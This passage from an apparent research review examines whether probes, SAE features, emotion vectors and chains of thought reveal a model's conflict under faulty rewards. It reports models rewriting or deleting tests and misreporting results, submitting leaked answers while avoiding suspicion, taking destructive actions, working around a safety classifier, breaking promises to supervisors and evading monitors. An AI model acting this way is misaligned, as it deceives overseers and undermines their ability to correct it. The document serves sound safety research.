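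Despite the paper's title, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer at any layer when the prompt included the user's opinion. It could answer the plain question, so the knowledge was in its weights, but the opinion had little to override in the sycophantic run. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests a reason. Models generally use information from the prompt to revise their answers, and they may give a user's opinion too much weight as evidence. If rewarding a model for answering 48 had a similar effect, a probe applied while it was answering might not find the correct answer, 24, even though the model would give it if the question were worded differently.

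A model's preference between the two answers can also change during reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and measured the model's preference between the unbiased and sycophantic answers at each point. For the triangle problem, this method could show whether the model prefers 48 from the start or switches from 24 to 48 partway through the derivation.

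Training on human approval can also weaken the link between what a model's probabilities favour and what it states. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that were given private information about products. The user wanted a particular feature, and the prompt indicated that the cheapest product had it, indicated that the product lacked it, or gave no information about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on user satisfaction.

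| Information in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure indifference to truth, the team also used a multiple-choice question to ask the model about each statement, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. It is 0 if the claims perfectly follow or perfectly reverse the beliefs, and 1 if the two are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth but had not become confused about it.

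That is probably right, but the index compares two kinds of output and doesn't use activations. It can also rise simply because the claims vary less, since claims that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with anything. Averaged over the three conditions, the share of positive claims rose from 40% to 83%. A shifted cutoff, like the one that made the small model always answer YES, could produce part of the change.

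The 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making their answers more accurate. If the models contained the correct answers, the reward would have created a wide gap between those answers and the models' output.

In one of the main experiments, however, the model usually couldn't have known the answer. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) re-examined the code for a task in which models answered questions about long stories. The code had cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, didn't see the story, so it could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. In the blog post's rerun of the original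 set-up, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they took the text away from both models again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the original result. They tested only one of the original reward set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval can encourage deception. Still, a persuasive wrong answer is evidence of a gap only if the model had the information to give the right one.

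### Probe readings during reinforcement learning

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closest to testing what happens under a bad reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion can be derived from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer DERIVABLE even without a valid proof, but rewarded UNDERIVABLE only if the model also correctly listed everything that could be derived.

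Before training, the model got this list right 77% of the time on the easier puzzles. If both answers score 1 point, an honest attempt at an underivable puzzle scores 0.77 points on average, while falsely answering DERIVABLE scores 1 every time. Under rewards like this, many models collapsed, giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the underivable puzzles.

The researchers fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still separated derivable from underivable puzzles with an AUC of 0.92–0.99. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had risen, so at the original cutoff the probe classed 55–98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' wrong answers. In models that ended training honest, the probe was still 91–99.6% accurate at that cutoff.

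The distinction between true and false had therefore survived, but the probe's reading on any one puzzle had become misleading. Suppose training raised the scores of underivable puzzles from −2 to +1 and those of derivable puzzles from +2 to +5. Under the old cutoff, +1 counts as "derivable", and it looks low only beside the scores of derivable puzzles. A gap calculated from one problem would miss the surviving distinction. To find it, developers would need to recalibrate the cutoff during training, using a set of problems with known answers.

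This experiment is encouraging, but it differs from the triangle problem in two important ways. A DERIVABLE answer received a higher reward with a valid proof than without one, so the model still benefited from working out what could be derived. The false answer was also the same on every puzzle, whereas 48 is specific to one problem.

An old probe can fail after training even when the model still holds the information it was built to detect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that some forms of training badly degraded the original detector, but that fitting a new linear probe restored detection. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result from Nabi, in which GRPO changed a probe's direction but a refitted probe was just as accurate. Refitting needs trustworthy labels, though. If the new probe's training set includes the mislabelled triangle,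 the probe is trained to treat 48 as correct.

When the reward is correct, a model's internal signs of error can stay stable during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in a small model's working and trained probes to detect them at 13 points during reinforcement learning. For one kind of mistake, adding 3 to a number, the probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840. Activations at the final answer changed much more, enough for a probe to tell early versions of the model from late ones with an AUC of 0.93. But the training was mild, raising first-attempt accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the reward never contradicted the model's existing knowledge.

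The changes from training also seem to concentrate near the output. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked SAE features through a training run. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, but 0.060 at layer 27. Together with the late-layer failures that Mallen and colleagues saw, this favours probing the middle layers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction representing truthfulness was very similar before and after post-training, which helps explain why probes trained before post-training often still work after it.

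### When training changes the belief

The worst case for a truth probe is that training changes what the model works out as well as what it says. A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. Many of the models kept choosing A when the researchers shuffled the options, and their accuracy fell towards chance. Such a model may have lost some of its mathematical ability, or it may still solve the problem and then ignore the result.

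Fine-tuning can change what a probe reads inside a model. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* applied probes trained on a Llama model to a version fine-tuned to judge its own answers. The readings matched the facts better after fine-tuning. The training data were correct in that case, but false labels could presumably make the readings less accurate.

The gap between the probe's probability for 24 and the output's would be zero whether both stayed at 0.9 or both fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Comparing the model with an earlier snapshot would show the change, but not whether it was for the worse, because a correct label that fixed a mistaken belief would produce an equally large change.

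Training on random wrong labels is weak evidence of how often beliefs change. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that a model still improved when 60% of its labels were wrong, although with 90% wrong it did worse than a model trained on a single correct example. The wrong labels were made by changing numbers at random. A model would seldom produce those answers, so most of these labels probably never led to a reward. Labels that match a tempting mistake, such as forgetting to halve the base times the height when finding a triangle's area, are more likely to change what the model works out.

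### A gap is not a conflict

Even a well-measured gap shows only that the activations contain information favouring one answer while the output favours another. Response conflict requires both answers to be strongly active as candidates for what the model writes next. The gap and response conflict can move in opposite directions. The table assumes that 24 and 48 are the only possible answers and measures conflict in the output as the product of their probabilities.

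| Probe's probability for 24 | Output probability for 24 | Gap | Conflict in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 6.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

As training makes 48 dominant, the gap keeps growing while the conflict peaks and then fades. A probe might therefore be most useful after thrashing has stopped, if the model still works out 24. In the last row, the model no longer works out 24, and neither measure detects anything.

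Researchers could test whether 24 is competing with 48 by weakening the direction for 24 in the activations. If it is competing, the model should become more confident in 48. If nothing changes, the information about 24 was probably present but didn't affect the answer. The choice of probe affects this test. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements influenced the output far more than the directions found by logistic regression.

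Whether the model registers the mismatch is a separate question, which Mallen and colleagues came close to answering with a detector. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for easy questions that the model answered truthfully, then flagged questions whose pattern of scores was unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95, without any examples of wrong answers. But the researchers' formula compared the layers, and the result doesn't show that the model made a similar comparison. The detector may also have responded to the name Bob.

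Better evidence would be an internal signal that appears when the model can work out 24 and training has rewarded 48, but not when it merely finds a problem hard or has memorised a correct answer. Features for guilt or desperation are candidates, but a truth probe can't show whether they respond to the mismatch. In the thrashing transcript, the model wrote that 24 was right and 48 was a mistake, so it must have represented the disagreement by then. A model that silently answers 48 could have an equally large mismatch without representing it.

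## What do activations show when a model games a grader or faces a broken task?

Activations can reveal reward hacking quite accurately, sometimes before the model has finished its answer. They also change when a model keeps failing at an impossible task. But a model can cheat because it has no correct answer, or cheat without any sign of hesitation, and in those cases there may be no response conflict to detect.

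### A classifier for hacking

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that scores every token a model writes. They began by fine-tuning two versions of the same model. One learned from ordinary instructions and answers, and the other from School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples that exploit weak scoring methods. The monitor works in five steps:

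1. Record the activations for each token in the model's last four layers.
2. Convert them into SAE features, using a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer.
3. Standardise and compress the features, then use a linear classifier to estimate the probability that they came from the hacking version.
4. Average the probabilities over all the tokens in the chain of thought (or in the answer, if there is no reasoning), and then over the four layers.
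5. Flag the response if the result is at least 0.5.

Averaging favours steady signals over brief ones. If 20 tokens in a 500-token chain of thought score 0.95 and the rest score 0.10, the average is only 0.134, so the monitor doesn't flag the response. A short burst of conflict just before the final answer could go undetected in the same way.

The team tested the monitor on models new to it, which had been fine-tuned on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples. They used the F1 score to compare its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags), and its maximum is 1.

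| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 can overstate how well a monitor works when hacks are common. If GPT-4o judged 80% of a model's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. A monitor could therefore score well by recognising the hacking version of a model, without detecting anything about the particular answer. This may have happened here, because the training labels identified the version of the model. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *HACKTRACE* and label each attempt by what the model did rather than by model version.

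The three model families also differed in how the signal changed during reasoning. In Llama it started high and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late after fine-tuning on 5% or 10% hacking examples, but was more even when the share was larger. These patterns held for chains of thought from 64 to 512 tokens long. A developer therefore couldn't rely on checking every model at the same point in its reasoning.

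Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor detects a learned tendency to hack, and its training didn't require a conflict between two answers. The models seem to have learned by imitating examples, without a reward, although the appendix lists the fine-tuning algorithm as GRPO, which uses one. The experiments therefore don't show how the signal would develop as a faulty reward gradually changed a model.

### Hacking that emerges during training

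Jiang and colleagues monitored models during reinforcement learning. Their coding agent, Qwen3-8B, could pass tests by taking shortcuts such as printing the expected outputs. They scored each token from the activations in two layers and averaged the eight highest scores, so a brief signal could still count. They measured accuracy by comparing honest and shortcut attempts at the same problem, so the monitor could not succeed merely by recognising hard problems. Its AUC was 0.987.

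A simple classifier using visible features of the finished files reached an AUC of 0.985, so the activations added little once the code was complete. Their main advantage was earlier detection. The activation monitor already had an AUC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the agent's last turn. These figures come from a model whose prompt permitted shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

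The team then subtracted a multiple of the monitor's score from the reward during GRPO. A strong penalty cut the share of cheats among solutions that passed the tests from 82–91% to 1–5%. Some training runs included problems whose tests contained a wrong expected value, so only a shortcut could pass. These problems are the closest coding equivalent to the mislabelled triangle. But the monitor was trained to treat a shortcut as the same behaviour whether the test was right or wrong. The results therefore show that the penalty can discourage cheating, but not whether activations can identify the wrong tests.

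In other experiments, models had little correct knowledge to compete with the hack. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3–4 billion parameters on coding problems and let them rewrite the tests. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems properly, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. When given easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never went back to hacking.

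Wu and Tang tracked hacking with a "shortcut" direction built from pairs of everyday sentences about legitimate and illegitimate ways of getting something done. Although the sentences had nothing to do with code, the direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.970. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51–0.57, and directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less consistently. Wu and Tang infer that the models represented hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. That would make sense if the models couldn't solve the problem, since they would have no correct program to suppress.

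A monitor can also miss hacks that differ from its training examples. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded a model for writing detailed biographies, and it learned to invent facts. Their probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. They also found that models can learn to evade a monitor when training penalises what the monitor detects.

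### Knowing that the hack is wrong

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closest to showing a model submitting an answer that it represents as wrong. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests that it could cheat in three ways. One was to return an object programmed to equal anything it was compared with, which made the tests pass. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated such an object as a valid solution to a sorting problem. By step 140, the model wrote that the object didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it.

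To find out how general this change was, the researchers showed successive versions of the model the same finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Between steps 40 and 200, the share of hacks the model described as correct fell from 82% to 14%, while the share it described as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%.

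Yang and colleagues saw the reverse with mislabelled mathematics problems, where accuracy on the affected problems fell behind as training continued. The difference may arise because an exploitable test rewards a model for understanding what the test fails to check, whereas working out 24 doesn't help a model write 48. If so, recognition of the fault could become easier to detect during training with an exploitable grader and harder with a wrong label.

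Beigi and colleagues also looked for these judgments in the activations. At step 200, they averaged the activations for solutions where the model gave a strong assessment and subtracted the average for those where it gave a weak one. They did this for each of three abilities: judging correctness, predicting whether the tests would accept a solution, and finding a way to exploit the tests. The resulting directions predicted which new solutions would get a strong assessment, with AUCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85 respectively.

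When the team applied the same directions to earlier versions of the model, the three abilities became visible at around steps 22, 43 and 96, well before frequent hacking began at about step 164. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. Ordinary test failures also became more common, so the directions may serve a broader purpose, such as adapting code to whatever the tests check.

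These readings don't establish response conflict, because the model was assessing someone's finished solution at the time. An experiment closer to the triangle problem would measure the honest solution and the hack as competing candidates during the same attempt.

The signal also persisted after the researchers corrected the reward. At around step 180, they began grading one copy of the model with complete tests that it couldn't cheat. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model could still explain about 73% of the sample hacks, almost the same share as before. When they brought back the exploitable tests, frequent hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high reading can therefore reflect a fault in the reward that developers have already fixed.

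### Features active during rule-breaking

Anthropic looked for similar signs in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

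The model submitted the leaked value and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. In this case, the activations mostly confirm what a reader could find in the chain of thought, where the model wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

In another episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote this plan, although the plan mentioned neither. But the activation verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check but don't show that the model thought this was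 wrong.

Hidden awareness of being graded is also an unreliable sign of a faulty reward. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking showed this awareness, nearly always only in the activations. The summary puts the actively exploitative share at 6%. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself. A developer who investigated every case would therefore find many episodes in which the model had recognised a grader but not exploited it.

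A feature that appears to represent danger can have opposite effects on a model's behavior. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

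Anthropic tested this feature by steering, or adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. Subtracting the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means without considering the risky search. Adding it also made the search less common, because the model more often identified the request as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more likely and a larger one led to refusal.

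Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and a negative attitude towards it. Weak activation may make the model consider the act, while strong activation may trigger a competing tendency to refuse. This would resemble response conflict, in which tendencies to act and to stop compete. But the evidence comes from artificially changing the feature, and doesn't show that both tendencies were strongly active in the original episode. Detecting the active feature with a monitor isn't enough to predict whether the model is about to break a rule or refuse.

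### How emotion vectors affect reward hacking

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes emotion vectors. The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They recorded the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get the "desperate" vector, they averaged the activations over the desperate stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

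This difference can still contain patterns unrelated to emotion, so the researchers measured how activations varied on emotionally neutral texts and removed the directions that accounted for half of that variation. They later measured how far the model's activations pointed in the vector's direction.

They tested its effect on seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Steering strength is a fraction of the average activation size, so +0.1 adds a vector a tenth of that size. The table gives the approximate share of attempts in which the model hacked the tests.

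| Vector | Strength −0.1 | Strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

In one task, the model had to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, but Python's fastest standard method took about five times that long. All the test lists had evenly spaced numbers, so the model could pass by using a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. Without steering, it did this in 30% of attempts. Adding the desperate vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 100%, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate to zero.

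When the researchers subtracted the calm vector, the transcript showed clear signs of emotion, including capital letters and the model openly asking whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding the desperate vector left no clear sign of emotion in the published example, so a text search for distress could miss some cases where an emotion vector is affecting behaviour. Because the researchers deliberately changed the activations, these experiments don't show how much of the hacking in ordinary training comes from natural changes in the same vectors.

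The vectors' names also make it easy to compare the model too closely with people. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the vectors change the model's output but argues that they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in biological systems. This is a reason not to treat a "desperate" reading as equivalent to the signals psychologists measure during response conflict.

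Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the vectors over transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning. Most of the highest readings came from tasks that called for emotional writing or prompts with emotional material. Some of the others came from apparent faults. The "panicked" vector was active when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20, and when it couldn't find a user whose account it had to change. The "hysterical" vector was active when the model kept rechecking a word count. The vectors can respond to contradictory data, but also to repeated doubt about a task that may have nothing wrong with it.

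### Desperation on tasks that cannot succeed

In the first of two longer examples in the Mythos Preview card, the model was asked to prove an inequality that was unprovable as written. It quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified but still attempted a proof. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose steadily and stayed high as the model said it was giving up and then kept trying.

The reading dropped when the model decided to set the free variables to zero and prove only that trivial case. The model went over this approach 56 times, and when it briefly doubted that the approach would work, the reading spiked again. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

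In the other example, the model had to answer a simple question, but its command-line tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" vector built up gradually, then fluctuated as the model tried stranger workarounds, such as hiding output in file names and sending it through internet address lookups. The "sorry" vector rose towards the end as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology.

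The model commented "This is getting desperate", so a text search would also have found the problem in this case. Counting empty tool results would have found it sooner and identified the fault directly. Emotion vectors would be more useful when the task looks normal from the outside, such as when the model is asked to prove an inequality that is subtly unprovable.

Both tasks were faulty, but neither example shows two answers competing as 24 and 48 did. The vectors seem to respond to repeated failure, which can also happen on a valid but difficult problem, such as the integral that frustrated Claude Opus 4.6. A developer would need to compare faulty tasks with sound ones that the model fails equally often to learn whether desperation helps identify faulty tasks beyond what the failure rate shows.

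It also matters when a monitor reads the activations. In the inequality example, activation of the desperation vector fell when the model settled for a proof of the wrong thing. In an unsteered attempt at the list-summing task, it fell when the improper solution passed the tests. A monitor that read activations only at the final answer might find low desperation in both cases. And if training rewards the improper solution, later attempts may go straight to it, without the failures that made the activation rise.

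### Calm before destructive acts

Distress is an even less reliable signal when the misconduct is a destructive action taken without permission. Anthropic collected sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken such actions, for example by deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. The researchers cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue it many times while they steered its activations.

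Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while adding vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism also increased deliberation and reduced the damage. Anthropic tentatively suggests that positive emotion concepts push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and consider the risks.

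The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the steps before a destructive action with those before a pause for thought in similar transcripts. Before the destructive actions, positive emotion vectors were more active on average, and negative ones were less active.

This seems to contradict the coding experiment, in which calm reduced reward hacking, but the two studies used different models and measured different behaviour. In the coding tasks, the honest approach kept failing, so desperation could push the model towards a shortcut. A destructive action may not require an earlier failure, because the model can treat an obstacle as something to remove and carry on.

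A detector that looks for distress would therefore miss misconduct that occurs without it, and could flag the cases where the model was most likely to stop and think. A detector based on the emotion vectors that rose during answer thrashing could also miss a wrong label once the model writes the labeled answer, 48, without hesitation.

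## Does the written reasoning report the conflict, and does training keep it honest?

Anyone who can see a model's chain of thought can search it for signs of conflict, without probes or emotion vectors. The triangle transcript contained the right answer, the wrong answer and a long complaint about the difference between them. Most reasoning is less explicit. Models sometimes write that they are putting the grader's preferences first, but they can also do this without mentioning it, and some kinds of training make them leave it out more often.

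### What to look for

The simplest check compares the answer a model derives with the answer it submits. On the triangle problem, a script could flag an attempt that derives 24 and submits 48, without knowing which is correct. The script would have to check every value the model derives, because the model ended its thrashing by writing that it would type 48, which matches the submission. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as deriving 24 cm² and submitting 0.0024 m².

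A reader can also look for remarks that a test or label seems wrong. These are more likely in coding, where the model can often open the tests and see that they contradict the instructions. A model solving a mathematics problem doesn't normally see the stored answer, so it can't point out that the label 48 is wrong. It can only guess what answer the grader expects or, as in thrashing, express surprise at what it keeps writing.

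Passages that weigh what the grader would reward against what is right would be more direct evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. They studied part of the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In tests of alignment, the share of samples where the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A keyword search would have missed some of the metagaming, because the model increasingly referred to whatever was judging it with words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which the researchers found only through extensive manual review.

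Talk about graders isn't enough to identify a faulty task. Late in this training, the model metagamed in 62.1% of samples on a coding task that was impossible to complete. But it also metagamed in 54.9% of samples on a task where it had to decide whether to falsify a log and could have reported the true readings.

Another of their comparisons suggests that conflict does play some part. The model answered test questions after learning either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. As training progressed, it wrote more about being evaluated, but only when a high score would block deployment. The questions were equally difficult in both cases, so difficulty alone can't explain the change.

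### Reasoning that names the conflict

OpenAI and Apollo Research created a conflict between a grader and a developer to see which one a model would follow. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two goals. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so they gave the model no example of an AI following the grader to imitate.

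Both copies then did a coding task that required a certain file-editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often they broke the promise, for an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

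In one published transcript, the late version wrote that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, and that the honest course was to report that it couldn't finish the task. It then predicted that the grader wouldn't pass such a report, because the unit tests would fail. It planned to make the promise and use the tool anyway, writing "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor".

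This transcript is close to a written report of response conflict, since the model described both actions and its reason for choosing one. But the researchers selected it for its clarity, and the invented documents supplied both sides of the conflict. It shows that a model can describe such a conflict, but gives little evidence of how often a model would do so in response to a real wrong label.

Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour because they didn't trust the written reasoning to reveal what caused the model's choices. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and when it does mention the grader, it usually mentions many other things too. Comparing two copies of the model with opposite beliefs about the grader avoids this problem. If the copies behave differently, the belief probably affected the choice, whatever the reasoning contains. This assumes that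 the fine-tuning changed only the intended beliefs, which the researchers didn't check broadly.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems whose tests the models could rewrite. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards whatever the documents said the grader liked. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. An exploitable grader can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, even on minor choices such as how to write a loop. Such a rise would give a developer reason to suspect the training tasks, but wouldn't show which ones were faulty.

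### How often the text reveals hacking

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could detect exploits by a stronger model by reading that model's chain of thought. GPT-4o did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and outputs. A program that fakes a test result can look like ordinary code to a monitor that hasn't seen the reasoning behind it.

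Models sometimes act to satisfy a grader without writing about the grader in their reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Even if every transcript that mentioned a grader ended in such an action, at least 7% of all transcripts would contain the action without the reasoning. The true share is probably higher, because a model can discuss a grader and then do what the user asked.

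The opposite error is also common. In a scenario where o3 could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model wrote more and more about oversight during training. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it started. A developer who tracked only the written reasoning might have concluded that the behaviour was getting worse.

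These rates depend heavily on the model and on what counts as a mention, so they aren't a general detection rate. They also come from studies of exploitable graders and artificial dilemmas. None of these studies measured the relevant figure for a wrong label such as 48, which is the share of affected attempts in which the model derives 24 or writes that something is wrong.

### Grader awareness that never reaches the text

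The Mythos Preview system card describes two training episodes in which the activations seemed to contain reasoning about a grader that did not appear in the text. Anthropic calls this rare. In the first episode, the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True. The activation verbalizer described the variable as a compliance marker meant for "potential checkers", but the model wrote nothing about grading.

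In the second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file. In its reasoning, it argued that deleting a file doesn't count as modifying it and that this one was redundant. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. Over about a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer described concerns about grading, including a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

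The second case is a particular problem for anyone relying on the text, because the model did write about a conflict, debating whether deleting a file broke the rule. If the verbalizer is right, the model was also considering whether a grader would notice, but left that out of the text.

But the verbalizer may be wrong. The prompt for this task mentioned that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer could have been picking up that mention. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoders were too limited to have learned one, and trusts the verbalizer because the descriptions recurred across so many tokens. That recurrence is some reassurance, but repeated readings of one transcript by one instrument can all share the same error. Anthropic also didn't test whether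 the hidden awareness affected what the model did.

Later models provide stronger evidence. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's finding that a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Digital Applied gives a figure of 24% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that figure covers only high-risk coding environments, so the two figures don't show that the rate rose from one generation to the next.

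Højmark and colleagues report that Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This kind of evidence was missing from the two Mythos Preview episodes. The steering result suggests that Fable 5 was using its representation of the grader to score well, although a model can use such information legitimately, for example to meet a formatting requirement.

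Written reasoning that doesn't mention a conflict is therefore hard to interpret. In the log-falsification task, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in this early training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader while still doing what it expected the grader to reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which explanation was right.

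### What happens when the reward depends on the reasoning

Penalising a model's written doubts would be a mistake, because GRPO would train the model to stop writing them. Suppose all eight attempts at the triangle problem answer 48, and in four of them the model writes that the answer should be 24. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every attempt scores 1, so there is no update and the doubts remain. If a developer deducts 0.1 points for contradictory reasoning, the four attempts with doubts score 0.9 and the other four still score 1. The update then makes the model less likely to write its doubts, while giving it no reason to change its answer.

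| Reasoning | Final answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the answer should be 24 | 48 | 4 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Expresses no doubt | 48 | 4 | 1.0 | +1 |

The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1. All eight attempts share the wrong answer, so their effects on that answer's probability roughly cancel, leaving pressure against writing the doubt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the penalty, so when all the answers agree, a deduction of only 0.01 would have the same effect.

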